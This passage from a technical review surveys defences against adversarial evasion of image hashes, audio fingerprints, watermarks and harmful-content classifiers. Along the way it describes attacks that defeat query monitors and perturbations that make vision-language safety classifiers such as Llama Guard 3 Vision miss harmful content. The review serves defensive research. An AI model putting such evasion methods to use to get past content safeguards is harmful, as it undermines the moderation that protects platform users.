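The defence that appeared to protect SSCD also made it much worse at recognising copies with ordinary distortions, raising its average miss rate on them from 0.5% to 23.6%. Some distortions had a much larger effect. After a crop that kept 90% of each side, the defended matcher missed 79.3% of copies, compared with 2.0% before. After a two-degree rotation, it missed 69.0%, compared with 1.3%. An uploader could therefore often evade the defended matcher by tilting the picture slightly, without using an adversarial attack.

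Some of this damage comes from smoothing alone, which raised SSCD's misses after the same crop to 35.0%. Smoothing caused nearly all of the damage to NeuralHash, whose misses rose from 0% to 24.5% with smoothing alone and to 26.7% with both defences. DINOHash's misses rose only from 1.3% to 6.4%, and those of HybridHash, which is also a neural network, from 0% to 2.0%. An operator would have to test its own hash before adopting either defence. False matches hardly changed for any of the eight hashes.

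Hardening also changes the picture that everyone sees. For several hashes, Sun and colleagues' own measurements contradict their claim that the change is imperceptible. On the structural similarity scale, where 1 means identical, hardened pictures averaged 0.70 for DINOHash and about 0.63 for SimDINO and ViT2Hash. The smallest white-box attack, at size 40, scored about 0.62, so hardening for the latter two hashes degraded the picture about as much as that attack did. The two CertPHash versions needed less alteration, with scores of 0.92 and 0.99. A gentler setting would preserve more of the picture but give less protection.

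A platform can harden only pictures that it handles before publication. Hardening cannot protect abuse images that already circulate, released films or photographs posted years ago, because people hold unhardened copies. The tests assumed that the attacker had only the hardened version. Hardening is also specific to one hash, so a photographer whose work appears on several platforms might need a different version for each.

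Smoothing can protect older material, but it takes a lot of computing. A certified comparison uses 5,100 noisy pairs, 100 to choose the majority answer and 5,000 to estimate its probability. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to classify 100,000 noisy copies of one photograph. At that speed, 5,100 copies would take between five and six seconds, and a platform with a million uploads a day would need about 65 graphics processors for the uploads alone, though newer hardware would reduce that number.

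The platform could do without the certificate and use fewer copies. With 100 copies, the 2019 program took 0.15 seconds per photograph but gave no answer for 12% of them. An attacker can also force a non-answer by altering a picture so that the results for its copies split almost evenly, so the platform would have to decide whether to count non-answers as matches.

Adding noise on the reference side also requires the operator to store either the reference picture or thousands of fingerprints of noisy versions of it. An operator that holds only one fingerprint per item could add noise only to the upload. Cohen and colleagues' proof would still apply, but the DualShield experiments did not test this version.

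A platform also cannot run thousands of comparisons against each of a billion references. It would normally use the ordinary hash to find a few candidates and smooth only those comparisons. But a copy that evades the ordinary hash may never become a candidate, so the first search would need a much looser threshold. The experiments compared each upload directly with its own reference, so they did not measure how well this looser search would work.

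### How hard DualShield's attackers tried

The white-box attacker in these tests in principle knew the hash, the threshold and the defence, but the attack may not have made full use of that knowledge. Sun and colleagues describe preparing a picture against the original or hardened reference, then running the smoothed matcher on it. They do not say that the attack averaged over the noise, which has been the standard way to attack a randomised defence since 2018, although they did use such averaging to harden the pictures.

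Against SSCD with both defences, the black-box attack of size 180 succeeded 17.7% of the time and the white-box attack only 10.0%, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. A white-box attacker could have used the black-box method, so 10.0% is too low an estimate of what such an attacker could achieve. Smoothing alone also cut the success rate against the PhotoDNA version of CertPHash from 100% to 0% at size 180, which is odd because the altered picture hardly resembles the original at that size. The hash may be that tolerant of noise, but a weak attack would give the same result.

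DualShield has therefore been only partly tested against adaptive attacks. Hardening probably does help, since the gain appeared for both kinds of attack, but the 11.8% average is best read as a lower limit on what a determined white-box attacker could achieve.

### Rotating the numbers inside a classical hash

PDQ, which has no trained network, sets the bits of its hash by comparing 256 wave-pattern coefficients with their median. A few coefficients are very large, but most are small and lie close to the median, so a slight change to the picture flips their bits. Jiang and colleagues tried to fix this weakness with RD-PHash.

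RD-PHash multiplies the vector of coefficients by a fixed random matrix before comparing them with the median. The matrix is orthonormal, so it rotates the vector without changing its length, spreading the energy of the few large coefficients over all of them.

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 20, 2, −1, −2 | 20, −2, 1, 2 |
| Hash | 1100 | 1001 |
| Smallest distance from the median | 1.5 | 0.5 |
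| Coefficients after rotation | 9.5, −9.5, 12.5, −8.5 | 10.5, −10.5, 7.5, −11.5 |
| Hash after rotation | 1010 | 1010 |
| Smallest distance from the median | 9 | 9 |

Flipping the weakest bit in picture A's hash now takes a change about six times as large. In tests on 400 pictures, attacks flipped up to 71% fewer bits with RD-PHash than with PDQ, the older hash pHash and CertPHash. The white-box attacker knew the matrix, so the defence doesn't depend on keeping it secret.

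The rotation may also make different pictures harder to tell apart. In the example, the two pictures had different hashes before the rotation but have the same one afterwards, because the large first coefficient now controls every bit. The effect must be much weaker with 256 coefficients, several of them large, but some unrelated pictures should still get more similar hashes. The rotated version of PDQ scored 1.00 in Jiang and colleagues' entropy test, the same as plain PDQ, but that test measures each bit separately and so misses bits that always change together. In the example, a large negative first coefficient would give 0101, so every bit could pass the test even though the whole hash held only one bit of information.

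Jiang and colleagues also measured how well RD-PHash separates altered copies from unrelated pictures. It did about as well as the plain hashes after compression and brightness changes, and better after cropping and rotation. These results rule out a gross failure, but the test's 1,000 photographs are too few to reveal the rare false matches that matter in a large database.

The evidence on attacks is weaker than the 71% figure implies. That figure counts flipped bits and doesn't show what share of copies would miss PDQ's match threshold. Jiang and colleagues say in their slides that they used one black-box and one white-box attack, and that they plan certification and a more comprehensive set of attacks. The white-box test is partly adaptive because the attacker knows the matrix, but nobody outside the team appears to have attacked the method yet.

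RD-PHash takes fewer than ten lines of code and no training, but it changes every fingerprint. PDQ's stored bits don't preserve the coefficients, so an operator would need the original pictures to compute new fingerprints. Organisations that share a database would have to switch to the same matrix together.

### Watching for repeated probes

Query monitoring compares each query to the detector with earlier ones, and refuses it or blocks the account if they are too similar. It targets black-box attackers, who usually have to send hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one file. It doesn't change the hash or the stored fingerprints.

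The first such systems kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could evade them by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses one history for all users. It computes one-way hashes of many small pieces of each picture and raises an alarm if enough of those hashes have appeared before. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. When it refused every suspicious query, no attack succeeded, whereas 78–100% had succeeded against the earlier, account-based system. It also performed well against several adaptive attacks that the researchers devised.

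In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) attacked Blacklight and three other monitors using only black-box access, with the monitors running throughout. An attacker can learn something from each refusal about how similar two queries may be. By using that information, they raised the success rate of their best attacks from near 0% to near 100% against all four defences. They also tried several modified versions of the monitors, which failed too.

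False alarms are the other weakness, because innocent users also send similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) showed this with pictures from fixed cameras. At its recommended settings, Blacklight raised an alarm for at least 96 of 100 harmless sequences. Tuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then caught only about half of the attacks.

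Lee and colleagues added a second check. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the classifier's scores for successive queries tend to be related, while those for harmless camera pictures should vary independently. The monitor first collects similar queries, using secret random settings that make the similarity test harder to evade, and then applies a statistical test to the order of their scores. It detected all 100 attack sequences in each of two picture collections and raised no false alarms on 300 harmless ones. In a mixed stream of queries, it detected attacks after an average of 20 to 45 queries.

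They also tried the 2023 adaptive attack on the first stage, using 20 pictures from each collection. It never succeeded within 50,000 queries, although it beat undefended classifiers after 20,000 to 35,000. Elsewhere in the paper they say the attack succeeds, but only with a lot of visible noise. Either way, this is the kind of test that Tramèr and colleagues warned about, because the attack was designed for earlier monitors and nobody adapted it to the new check on the order of the scores.

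In *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a monitor around a peak-based audio fingerprint like Shazam's to protect speech recognition from attackers who hide voice commands in songs or speech. The monitor compares each recording's fingerprint with those of the previous 75 recordings and raises an alarm if they are too similar on average. Unlike cleaning the audio, this does not damage harmless recordings.

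Detection rates were 98% and 85% for two attacks that used music, and 84% and 82.5% for two that used speech. These figures are the share of queries the alarms covered, not the share of attackers caught. At least two of the attacks are white-box methods, which an attacker can run on a private copy of the recogniser. The service would never receive those queries, so a high detection rate for them means little in practice.

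Guo and colleagues tested their monitor against an attacker who mixes in unrelated decoy recordings.

| Share of decoys | Detection rate, music | Detection rate, speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 83% |
| 25% | 89% | 83% |
| 50% | 55% | 82% |
| 60% | 3% | 1.5% |

Although the monitor fails their own adaptive test, they conclude that the defence is robust, because an attack with so many decoys would take too many queries. But at 60% decoys, an attacker needs only two and a half times as many queries. For the music attack that used the fewest queries, that means about 375 instead of 150, which would hardly deter an attacker.

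None of these studies protected a copy matcher, and monitoring uploads to a large platform would be harder than monitoring queries to an image classifier, because thousands of people may upload slightly different versions of the same news clip or joke picture within hours. Lee and colleagues dismiss such cases with a second check that needs a score for every query, which a matcher could supply from its similarity values. But if the platform tells uploaders only whether a file got through, an attacker has little to react to, and the pattern in the scores might be too weak to detect.

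Monitoring, like randomly flipping hash bits, suits a hash that stays on the company's servers. It can't detect attacks prepared elsewhere, such as the perturbations that Saadatpanah and colleagues made using a stand-in model before uploading anything to YouTube.

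## Laboratory experiments on audio

Most attempts to make music fingerprints more robust use data augmentation. Researchers train a neural network to give original clips and distorted copies similar fingerprints, using a loss similar to the contrastive loss that Li and colleagues used for images. They choose the distortions at random instead of searching for the most damaging ones.

### Fingerprints trained on distorted music

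In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) started from foundation models, large networks that have already learned general features from many recordings. They used MuQ and MERT, which were trained on music, and BEATs, which was trained on sounds of all kinds. Each model turns a stretch of audio into 1,024 numbers. They added two layers that reduce these to a fingerprint of 256 numbers, and trained the result on 300,000 music samples.

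The training changed the tempo of clips to between 0.7 and 1.5 times the original and their pitch by up to five semitones (a semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys). It also added noise, reverberation and echo, filtered out high or low frequencies, and compressed the clips heavily with Encodec, a neural codec.

In the main test, the researchers altered 10-second clips from 1,000 of the 5,000 reference tracks and counted how often the right track ranked first. GraFPrint and NAFP are earlier neural fingerprints, and Dejavu is an open-source program that works like Shazam.

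| Alteration | MuQ | GraFPrint | NAFP | Dejavu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 96% | 58% | 39% | 25% |
| Pitch | 94% | 97% | 91% | 91% |
| Tempo and pitch | 87% | 67% | 55% | 12% |
| Noise | 97% | 90% | 84% | 71% |
| Reverberation | 100% | 84% | 86% | 80% |
| Noise and reverberation | 90% | 80% | 78% | 52% |
| Only a middle band kept | 63% | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Low frequencies removed | 73% | 47% | 42% | 12% |
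| High frequencies removed | 74% | 95% | 96% | 87% |
| Echo | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Encodec compression | 96% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Average | 88% | 68% | 63% | 49% |

MuQ averaged 20 points higher than GraFPrint, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data augmentation, because Singh and colleagues do not report whether they retrained GraFPrint and NAFP on the same alterations. They trained MERT and BEATs in the same way as MuQ, and these averaged only 74% and 70%, so the choice of foundation model evidently mattered a great deal. BEATs did only slightly better than GraFPrint, despite its training on distorted music.

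MuQ was still weak against filters. It missed at least a quarter of the clips for every type of filter, and it did worse than Dejavu on clips with the high frequencies removed. The researchers leave finding the cause to later work.

They also tested how well the program finds the start and end of a copied passage. It compares the time of each matching segment in the upload with its time in the reference, and fits a straight line through these points. Because the line can slope, it also fits a copy that runs uniformly faster or slower, whereas Wang's matcher needs every pair of peaks to have the same time shift. In identifying the right tracks, MuQ's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 95.5% with 99 reference files, against 78.0% for GraFPrint. With 953 files, the scores were 87.3% and 81.3%. Both databases are small, and MuQ's lead fell from 17.5 points to 6 in the larger one,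 so it may not hold in a catalogue of millions.

Singh and colleagues tested no optimised perturbations. They name changes made on purpose to avoid detection as a subject for future work.

### More realistic distortions

Augmentation helps more when the training distortions closely resemble the real ones. In *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification*, Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues (2025) improved NAFP step by step into a new fingerprint, NMFP. They tested it on music recorded with phones and other devices in bars, nightclubs and concert halls. The table shows how often one second of such a recording was enough to find the right track after each successive change.

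| Change | Tracks identified |
|---|---|
| NAFP, retrained by the team | 33.6% |
| More varied noise, rooms and microphones | 39.4% |
| Clips from one track no longer treated as unrelated | 45.5% |
| Longer reverberation | 49.3% |
| Reverberation from the preceding second included | 50.6% |
| More of the bass kept | 54.5% |
| Larger batches and a different loss | 63.9% |

About 11 of the 30 points gained came from the three changes that made the distortions more realistic. The same series of changes gained only 14 points on artificially distorted clips, so a test without real recordings would have shown only about half of the gain.

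The real-world scores may still be too high, because the test included only recordings that an existing fingerprinting system had matched and people had then checked. The recordings also come from rooms full of people, whereas a copyright filter mostly receives files directly, so crowd noise matters less for a filter and deliberate alteration matters more.

### Small changes of pitch and tempo

Kazempourradi and colleagues compared NMFP with two older programs, Chromaprint and audfprint, which need no training. They set each program's threshold so that about 1% of unrelated clips would match something. NMFP then detected 86.2% of the altered clips, Chromaprint 70.4% and audfprint 66.0%. Some of NMFP's lead may be due to its training music coming from the same archive as the test music.

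When the pitch rose by two semitones, NMFP ranked the right track first for only 6% of clips, audfprint for 7% and Chromaprint for 1%. The researchers also measured the smallest change that ended a match. For Chromaprint and audfprint, the median pitch change was a quarter of a semitone, or about 1.5% in frequency, which was the smallest step tested. A tempo change of 5% was typically enough for Chromaprint, and 2% for audfprint.

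These results cast doubt on the pitch scores in Singh and colleagues' table. Dejavu, like Shazam, stores the frequencies of peaks, and a shift of several semitones changes all of them. It should have failed on most of the clips, yet it scored 91%. Perhaps the shifts were much smaller than the stated range, or the program that was meant to apply them did not work properly. MuQ's 94% is therefore weak evidence that augmentation solves the problem. Its tempo results are more convincing, because the older programs failed on those clips as expected.

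*POLARIS* (2026), which presents a new fingerprint that needs no training, considers only distortions that don't change the overall pitch or tempo.

An operator could instead look up each upload at several pitches. Covering two semitones in either direction in quarter-semitone steps would take 17 look-ups and give each non-infringing upload 17 chances of a false match. Checking each pitch at ten tempos would raise the number of look-ups to 170.

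CLAP, a network that represents the general sound of a recording, ranked the right track first for 91% of the clips with raised pitch. That fell to 17% for clips with added noise at a tenth of the music's power, a level that hardly affected the other programs. A white-box attack on CLAP succeeded on all 60 tracks, even when the perturbation had only about a ten-thousandth of the music's power.

The same perturbations didn't transfer to Chromaprint, which still matched every track. Saadatpanah and colleagues' perturbations had transferred to AudioTag and Content ID, but they were made using a stand-in built to resemble such services. How well an attack transfers evidently depends on how similar the two fingerprinting methods are, so a platform could gain some protection by running two very different ones.

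### Designing for speed changes

A detector's design can also make it resistant to a known alteration. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, using a content classifier that recognises AI-generated music. Music generators leave faint peaks at particular frequencies, and changing the speed of the music moves these peaks away from where a detector looks for them.

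Playing a recording 25% faster moves peaks at 8,000 and 11,200 hertz to 10,000 and 14,000 hertz. The gap between them grows, but the higher frequency is still 1.4 times the lower. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances, the pattern therefore shifts without changing shape. The new detector learns this pattern and slides it along the scale to find the best fit.

The next table compares it with an earlier detector by Afchar and colleagues on music from Suno, a commercial generator. Track speeds ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original. The figures are the share of generated tracks each detector found, calculated from the published F1 scores and precision.

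| Detector | Training tracks | Original speed | Changed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | unaltered | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Earlier design | speed changed | 92% | 60% |
| New design | unaltered | 99.7% | 58% |
| New design | speed changed | 99% | 98% |

Without augmentation, the earlier detector failed completely on altered tracks. Augmentation improved its performance on them but made it worse on unaltered tracks. The new design without augmentation did about as well on altered tracks as the earlier detector did with it. The new design reached 98% only when combined with augmentation, although Dugelay and colleagues present it as an alternative to augmentation.

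It also solves only the problem it was designed for. When the pitch changed but the duration did not, the detector found only about 16% of the generated tracks. It still scored a generated track higher than a genuine one 96% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch many more. The researchers did not test compression or equalisation.

A music fingerprint could use the same principle by storing the ratios between peak frequencies instead of the frequencies themselves. But ratios carry less information, so unrelated songs would share more of them by chance.

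### Perturbation size and audibility

Adversarial training usually limits changes with norms that are poorly suited to sound. Loud music masks quieter sounds at similar frequencies, so the same noise may be inaudible in a chorus and obvious in a pause.

A change that is hard to hear can also have a large norm. If someone plays a 50-hertz bass note 1% faster, the copy is half a cycle ahead after one second, so its peaks coincide with the original's troughs. The difference between the two waves is then twice as large as the note, although few listeners would notice the change. Adversarial training limited to small norms would never include such a copy.

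In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch with 200 volunteers. They altered 10-second music clips in six ways, including three kinds of noise, changes of pitch and speed, and a reduced range of loudness. The volunteers rated 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips, and chose which of two altered versions sounded closer to the original. The table shows how well several measures agreed with these choices, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

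| Measure | Agreement with listeners |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio (power of the music divided by power of the change) | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, a model of human hearing | 0.31 |
| Distance between features of MERT | 0.44 |
| The researchers' own model | 0.65 |

Liu and colleagues call the six alterations adversarial, but they chose them at random and did not optimise them against a detector. Mixing noise with changes of speed also makes the signal-to-noise ratio look like an especially poor measure, because the ratio means little once two waves no longer line up. The ratio may rank two kinds of noise better than 0.26 suggests. But Duan and colleagues found similarly weak agreement for the usual norms in their listening test on Content ID.

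### Training against changes that sound small

Unlike Duan and colleagues' measure of audibility, Liu and colleagues' model suits adversarial training because it is a neural network whose gradient a program can follow. Liu and colleagues used the model to train CoverHunter, which finds other performances of the same song. In the inner search during training, they looked for the most harmful change within a limit on perceived difference.

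The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 when every version of a song ranks ahead of all other songs. The right-hand column gives the worst result over a set of attacks.

| Training of CoverHunter | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.845 | 0.021 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the norm | 0.820 | 0.315 |
| Adversarial, with a simpler model of similarity | 0.831 | 0.415 |
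| Adversarial, with the full perceptual model | 0.835 | 0.535 |

The perceptual limit gave more protection than the norm and lowered accuracy without an attack by only one point, compared with two and a half for the norm. A music genre classifier showed the same pattern. Its accuracy under attack rose from 3.5% to 33.0% with the norm and to 46.5% with the perceptual limit.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Liu and colleagues describe the test attacks only as strong and perceptual. If those attacks obeyed the same perceptual limit used in training, the comparison favours their method. They also report none of the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for detecting a weak attack. Their model takes the settings of each alteration as an input, but they do not explain what it receives when the alteration is unknown, as it would be for a real upload.

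CoverHunter is the closest published system to an adversarially trained music fingerprint. However, it has to recognise a song regardless of the singer, key and arrangement, while a copyright fingerprint usually has to find one particular recording.

### Worst-case filters

An equaliser makes some frequencies louder and others quieter, and music can still sound natural afterwards even when the wave has changed a lot. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, trained content classifiers against the most harmful filter of this kind. With a limit of ε = 0.1, the filter can multiply the level of each frequency band by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, but the factor must stay the same throughout the clip. For the main network they tested, the attacker therefore controls only 128 numbers, far fewer than in an attack that can alter every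 moment separately.

The experiments used three datasets: NSynth (about 306,000 notes from musical instruments), ESC-50 (everyday sounds such as barking dogs) and SpeechCommands (35 spoken words). Even weak filters greatly reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks on all three, although training had included several kinds of data augmentation. In nearly every case, the optimised filters reduced accuracy significantly more than the most damaging filters found by random search.

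Adversarial training made the networks much more accurate under attack on all three collections, even when the training filters were very weak. The gain shrank when the test filters were stronger than the limit used in training. Accuracy on unaltered sounds fell slightly, and fell more for networks trained on strong filters. Dettmer and colleagues report the accuracies only in graphs, so exact figures are not available. On the two larger collections, training took up to ten times as long.

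A better attack would probably lower the accuracy measured for strong filters. At ε = 1, the attacker is allowed to multiply every band by zero, which silences the clip and leaves nothing to recognise. The search did not reliably find this obvious solution, and that failure is a sign of a weak attack by Athalye and colleagues' criteria.

The experiment matters for copyright detection mainly because filters were also MuQ's weak point. Singh and colleagues applied random filters, and an optimised one would presumably do more harm. But Dettmer and colleagues' networks choose from at most a few dozen categories, which is much easier than telling millions of songs apart.

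### Retraining detectors of cloned voices

Cloned-voice detectors are also content classifiers, and their developers have tested more directly whether resistance to one alteration carries over to others. *DeePen* (2025) retrained such a detector on one kind of altered recording at a time and measured how its performance changed on 17 kinds. The table gives some of the results in points.

| Retrained on | Effect on that alteration | Effect on autotuned speech | Average effect |
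|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | +38.1 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Amplitude modulation | +16.6 | −11.7 | +0.4 |
| Autotune | +15.9 | +15.9 | +0.2 |
| Background music | +12.0 | −12.8 | +1.1 |
| Equalisation | −0.4 | −14.1 | −1.1 |

Retraining usually fixed the alteration it targeted, but the average gain was tiny, and several versions became much worse at recognising autotuned fakes. So an operator who retrains after each newly discovered evasion has to repeat all the old tests.

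*Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a program that Resemble AI uses to search for sequences of everyday alterations, such as compression followed by noise, that fool the voice detector it sells but leave the speech clear. Some sequences fooled the detector reliably, and the company uses them to retrain it. Each alteration is an ordinary distortion, but the sequence is adversarial because the program chooses it for its effect on the detector. Random augmentation might never include the most harmful combinations.

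Other developers use gradients to search for perturbations. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, limit this search to selected frequency bands, because speech generators tend to leave their clearest traces between 4,000 and 8,000 hertz. The network learns from both the original and the perturbed version of each recording. Its equal error rate averaged 1.51% across three public collections, meaning that it misjudged 1.51% of real recordings and the same share of fakes when the threshold was set to make the two rates equal. This figure measures how well the detector handles unfamiliar fakes and is not evidence that it withstands attacks.

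An earlier method, F-SAT, also concentrates on high frequencies. According to *SHIELD* (2025), F-SAT improved accuracy on both attacked and unattacked recordings. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that adversarial learning also helps a system in which a language model decides which analysis tools to use. Its tests covered compression, filtering, noise and changes of pitch and tempo, so they measure resistance to ordinary distortions.

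These methods transfer to music copyright detection more easily than the results do. A voice detector relies on traces of synthesis, which compression or a filter may remove without affecting the words. A music fingerprint can use the melody, the rhythm and everything else in the recording, so more evidence survives such a change.

### Cleaning and smoothing audio

Dettmer and colleagues list local smoothing and downsampling as conventional defences for audio classifiers. Local smoothing averages neighbouring values of the sound wave, and downsampling keeps fewer values per second. Neither adds much to a typical music fingerprint, which already simplifies its input, as an image hash does. NMFP, for example, keeps only 8,000 values per second.

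More elaborate programs, known as purifiers, try to reconstruct the clean recording. The evidence on them comes from the reverse situation, where the defender adds the perturbation. AntiFake and SafeSpeech make faint changes to someone's speech so that cloning programs cannot imitate the voice. *TTS-Guard* (2026), which proposes a different kind of protection, found that purifiers largely undid both. Purifiers can evidently remove some adversarial perturbations from speech, but this result doesn't show that they would stop one designed to survive them. Most cleaning defences for images failed against perturbations designed that way.

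Randomised smoothing would guarantee protection only against very small perturbations. Suppose a matcher recognises a 10-second clip of 80,000 values (8,000 per second) under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where the loudest possible peak is 1. With 5,000 noisy copies, the certified l2 radius is about 0.30, as it was for pictures. The perturbation that fooled AudioTag could change each value by up to 0.03. Changing all 80,000 values by that much gives an l2 size of 8.5, which is 28 times the certified radius.

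### Watermarks

Some detectors check a recording for a watermark, an inaudible signal that the owner or an AI generator embeds before release. They can do this without a fingerprint or a reference copy.

*SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 audio watermarking schemes and reproduced nine of them. It tested these nine against 22 types of removal attack, in 109 configurations, on recordings of speech and singing. The attacker knew nothing about the schemes and could not query the detector. None of the nine survived every attack.

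The table shows how many schemes kept their watermark both when the altered recording had to sound very good and when it had to sound only moderately good.

| Alteration | Schemes that survived, of nine |
|---|---|
| Pitch shift | 0 |
| Time stretch | 2 |
| White noise | 2 |
| MP3 compression | 3 |
| High frequencies removed | 4 |
| Background noise | 5 |
| Low frequencies removed | 8 |

After a pitch shift that left the sound quality high, every detector read fewer than 60% of the hidden bits correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Playing the recording through a loudspeaker and re-recording it from five metres away also defeated all nine detectors. Programs that convert speech into another voice defeated the detectors in every case the researchers tested. The most robust scheme, Timbre, withstood nearly all of the other digital alterations. Wen and colleagues attribute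 this partly to the wide range of distortions in its training.

Individual results depend on the settings. WavMark failed Wen and colleagues' MP3 test, but Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered all of its bits after MP3 compression. Both groups found that pitch changes defeat watermarks, as they do most fingerprints. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' comparison, the AudioSeal watermark returned the correct key for 24% of altered clips, while Chromaprint identified 67%. Using both raised the total only to 71%.

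AudioSeal's key has 16 bits, which allows 65,536 keys. In a catalogue of ten million songs, about 150 songs would share each key. A platform could use such a watermark to show that a recording belongs to a protected collection, but would need a fingerprint to identify the song.

Newer schemes are stronger in their developers' own tests. *LambdaMark* (2026) again found that no existing watermark survived every removal attempt, but it detected its own watermark in 98.5% of cases under one strong attack. *MusicMark* (2026) embeds the watermark while an AI system generates the music, and still detected it in 99.8% of cases after a program turned the song into a cover version. This could help platforms identify AI-generated music if the company running the generator cooperates, but it can't protect songs that already exist.

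Owners also cannot fix a watermark after release, because unprotected or weakly protected copies are already circulating. But an operator that keeps its reference recordings can replace a broken fingerprint at any time.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on adversarially training a fingerprint to find particular music recordings. The case for adversarial training in copyright detection therefore rests on results for pictures, cover songs and audio classifiers.

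Such an experiment could start from NMFP or from Singh and colleagues' version of MuQ, since both are neural networks with usable gradients. To use a peak-based fingerprint, researchers would first have to build a trainable imitation of it, which Saadatpanah and colleagues have shown how to do. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, they would also have to train a second copy on the same music with the same random distortions but without the inner search.

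The search would have to cover several kinds of change. A perceptual limit suits added sound, but filters and changes to pitch and tempo need their own limits. The *DeePen* results suggest that training on only one kind of change could leave a detector unprotected against the others or make it more vulnerable to them. Listeners should then check whether the strongest remaining attacks sound acceptable, because an evasion that ruins the music matters less to a rights holder.

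As with pictures, the test would need a fixed match threshold and a database large enough to measure very rare false matches, including those between remixes, live versions and songs built on the same sample. It would also need attacks designed against the trained fingerprinting model, both attacks made with full access to that model and attacks developed on a substitute model.

Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Araz and colleagues trained a version of NMFP in about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. A three-step inner search would raise this to roughly 60 hours, and even with the tenfold increase that Dettmer and colleagues observed, training would take less than a week.

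## Laboratory experiments on classifiers of harmful images and text

A content classifier has no reference copy to compare an item with, and often there is no definite answer because people disagree about whether the item belongs in the forbidden category. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled about 13,000 pictures as safe, unsafe or unclear, using the definitions of 11 unsafe categories in OpenAI's content policy. Agreement between their labels was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A classifier trained on such labels learns an imprecise boundary between safe and unsafe, and an item close to that boundary may need only a slight change to pass as safe.

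The attacker also has more freedom than someone uploading a pirated film, who has to preserve the film. Someone who wants to spread hatred can write a new insult or draw a new picture. The usual norms can't measure such changes, and it may be unclear whether the new version is still harmful. Qu and colleagues, for instance, call it an open question whether an unsafe scene is still unsafe in an artistic style. A high evasion rate therefore means little unless people have checked that the altered items are still harmful.

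### Unsafe-image classifiers

Qu and colleagues attacked seven classifiers that they could run on their own computers. Five were specialised programs, such as NudeNet, which detects nudity. The other two used LLaVA and InstructBLIP, general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures. The white-box attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 of 255 levels. This is less than a third of the usual limit in the image-matching experiments.

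The table gives the share of real photographs that each classifier still judged correctly, out of those it had judged correctly before the attack.

| Classifier | Random noise | 100-step gradient search | DeepFool, another white-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| Q16 | 100% | 0.2% | 17% |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9% | 0.1% | 42% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 47% | 16% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 71% | 46% |

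The other two specialised classifiers also failed almost completely against the gradient search. Qu and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose models are the most robust, and give LLaVA an average score of 73% over four kinds of perturbation. But that average includes random noise and a weak one-step attack. An attacker can use whichever method works best, and against such an attacker LLaVA's score is at most 46%. The figures also combine unsafe pictures made to look safe with safe pictures made to look unsafe, so they don't measure evasion alone.

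NudeNet tolerates much stronger noise when the noise is random than when it is optimised to fool the detector. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), NudeNet's average confidence that a picture contained nudity fell from 0.77 to 0.68 under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and to 0.25 at 0.15. If both papers use the same colour scale, the random changes at 0.05 were typically five times as large as the attacker's limit but lowered confidence only slightly, while the optimised changes fooled NudeNet on every photograph.

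Qu and colleagues then trained LLaVA further on their own labelled pictures and called the result PerspectiveVision. It judged 93% of pictures correctly under the gradient search and 94% under DeepFool. On AI-generated pictures from another collection, the figures were 89% and 88%.

This gain is surprisingly large because the training included no adversarial examples, and the specialised classifiers failed even though they had also learned from labelled pictures. Fine-tuning may have made the network so confident that the gradient almost vanished and could no longer guide the attack's search reliably. Qu and colleagues reused their earlier attack settings instead of designing an attack for the new model, so PerspectiveVision's robustness remains uncertain.

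The adversarially trained CLIP of Croce and colleagues is better evidence, because its developers checked their attack more thoroughly.

Meta has tested its own classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which screens pictures and questions sent to a language model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that perturbations of up to 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the classifier misjudged from 21% to 70%. Meta's researchers recommended adversarial training before deployment.

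Attackers can also make Llama Guard reject harmless pictures. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested several ways of doing this. With one existing method and a limit of 8/255, Llama Guard flagged 95% of harmless pictures when they came with the questions used to prepare the attack, and 64% when they came with new requests. Doubling the limit raised the rate for new requests only to 69%. Lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more evasion would presumably make such attacks easier.

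### Commercial services and ordinary distortions

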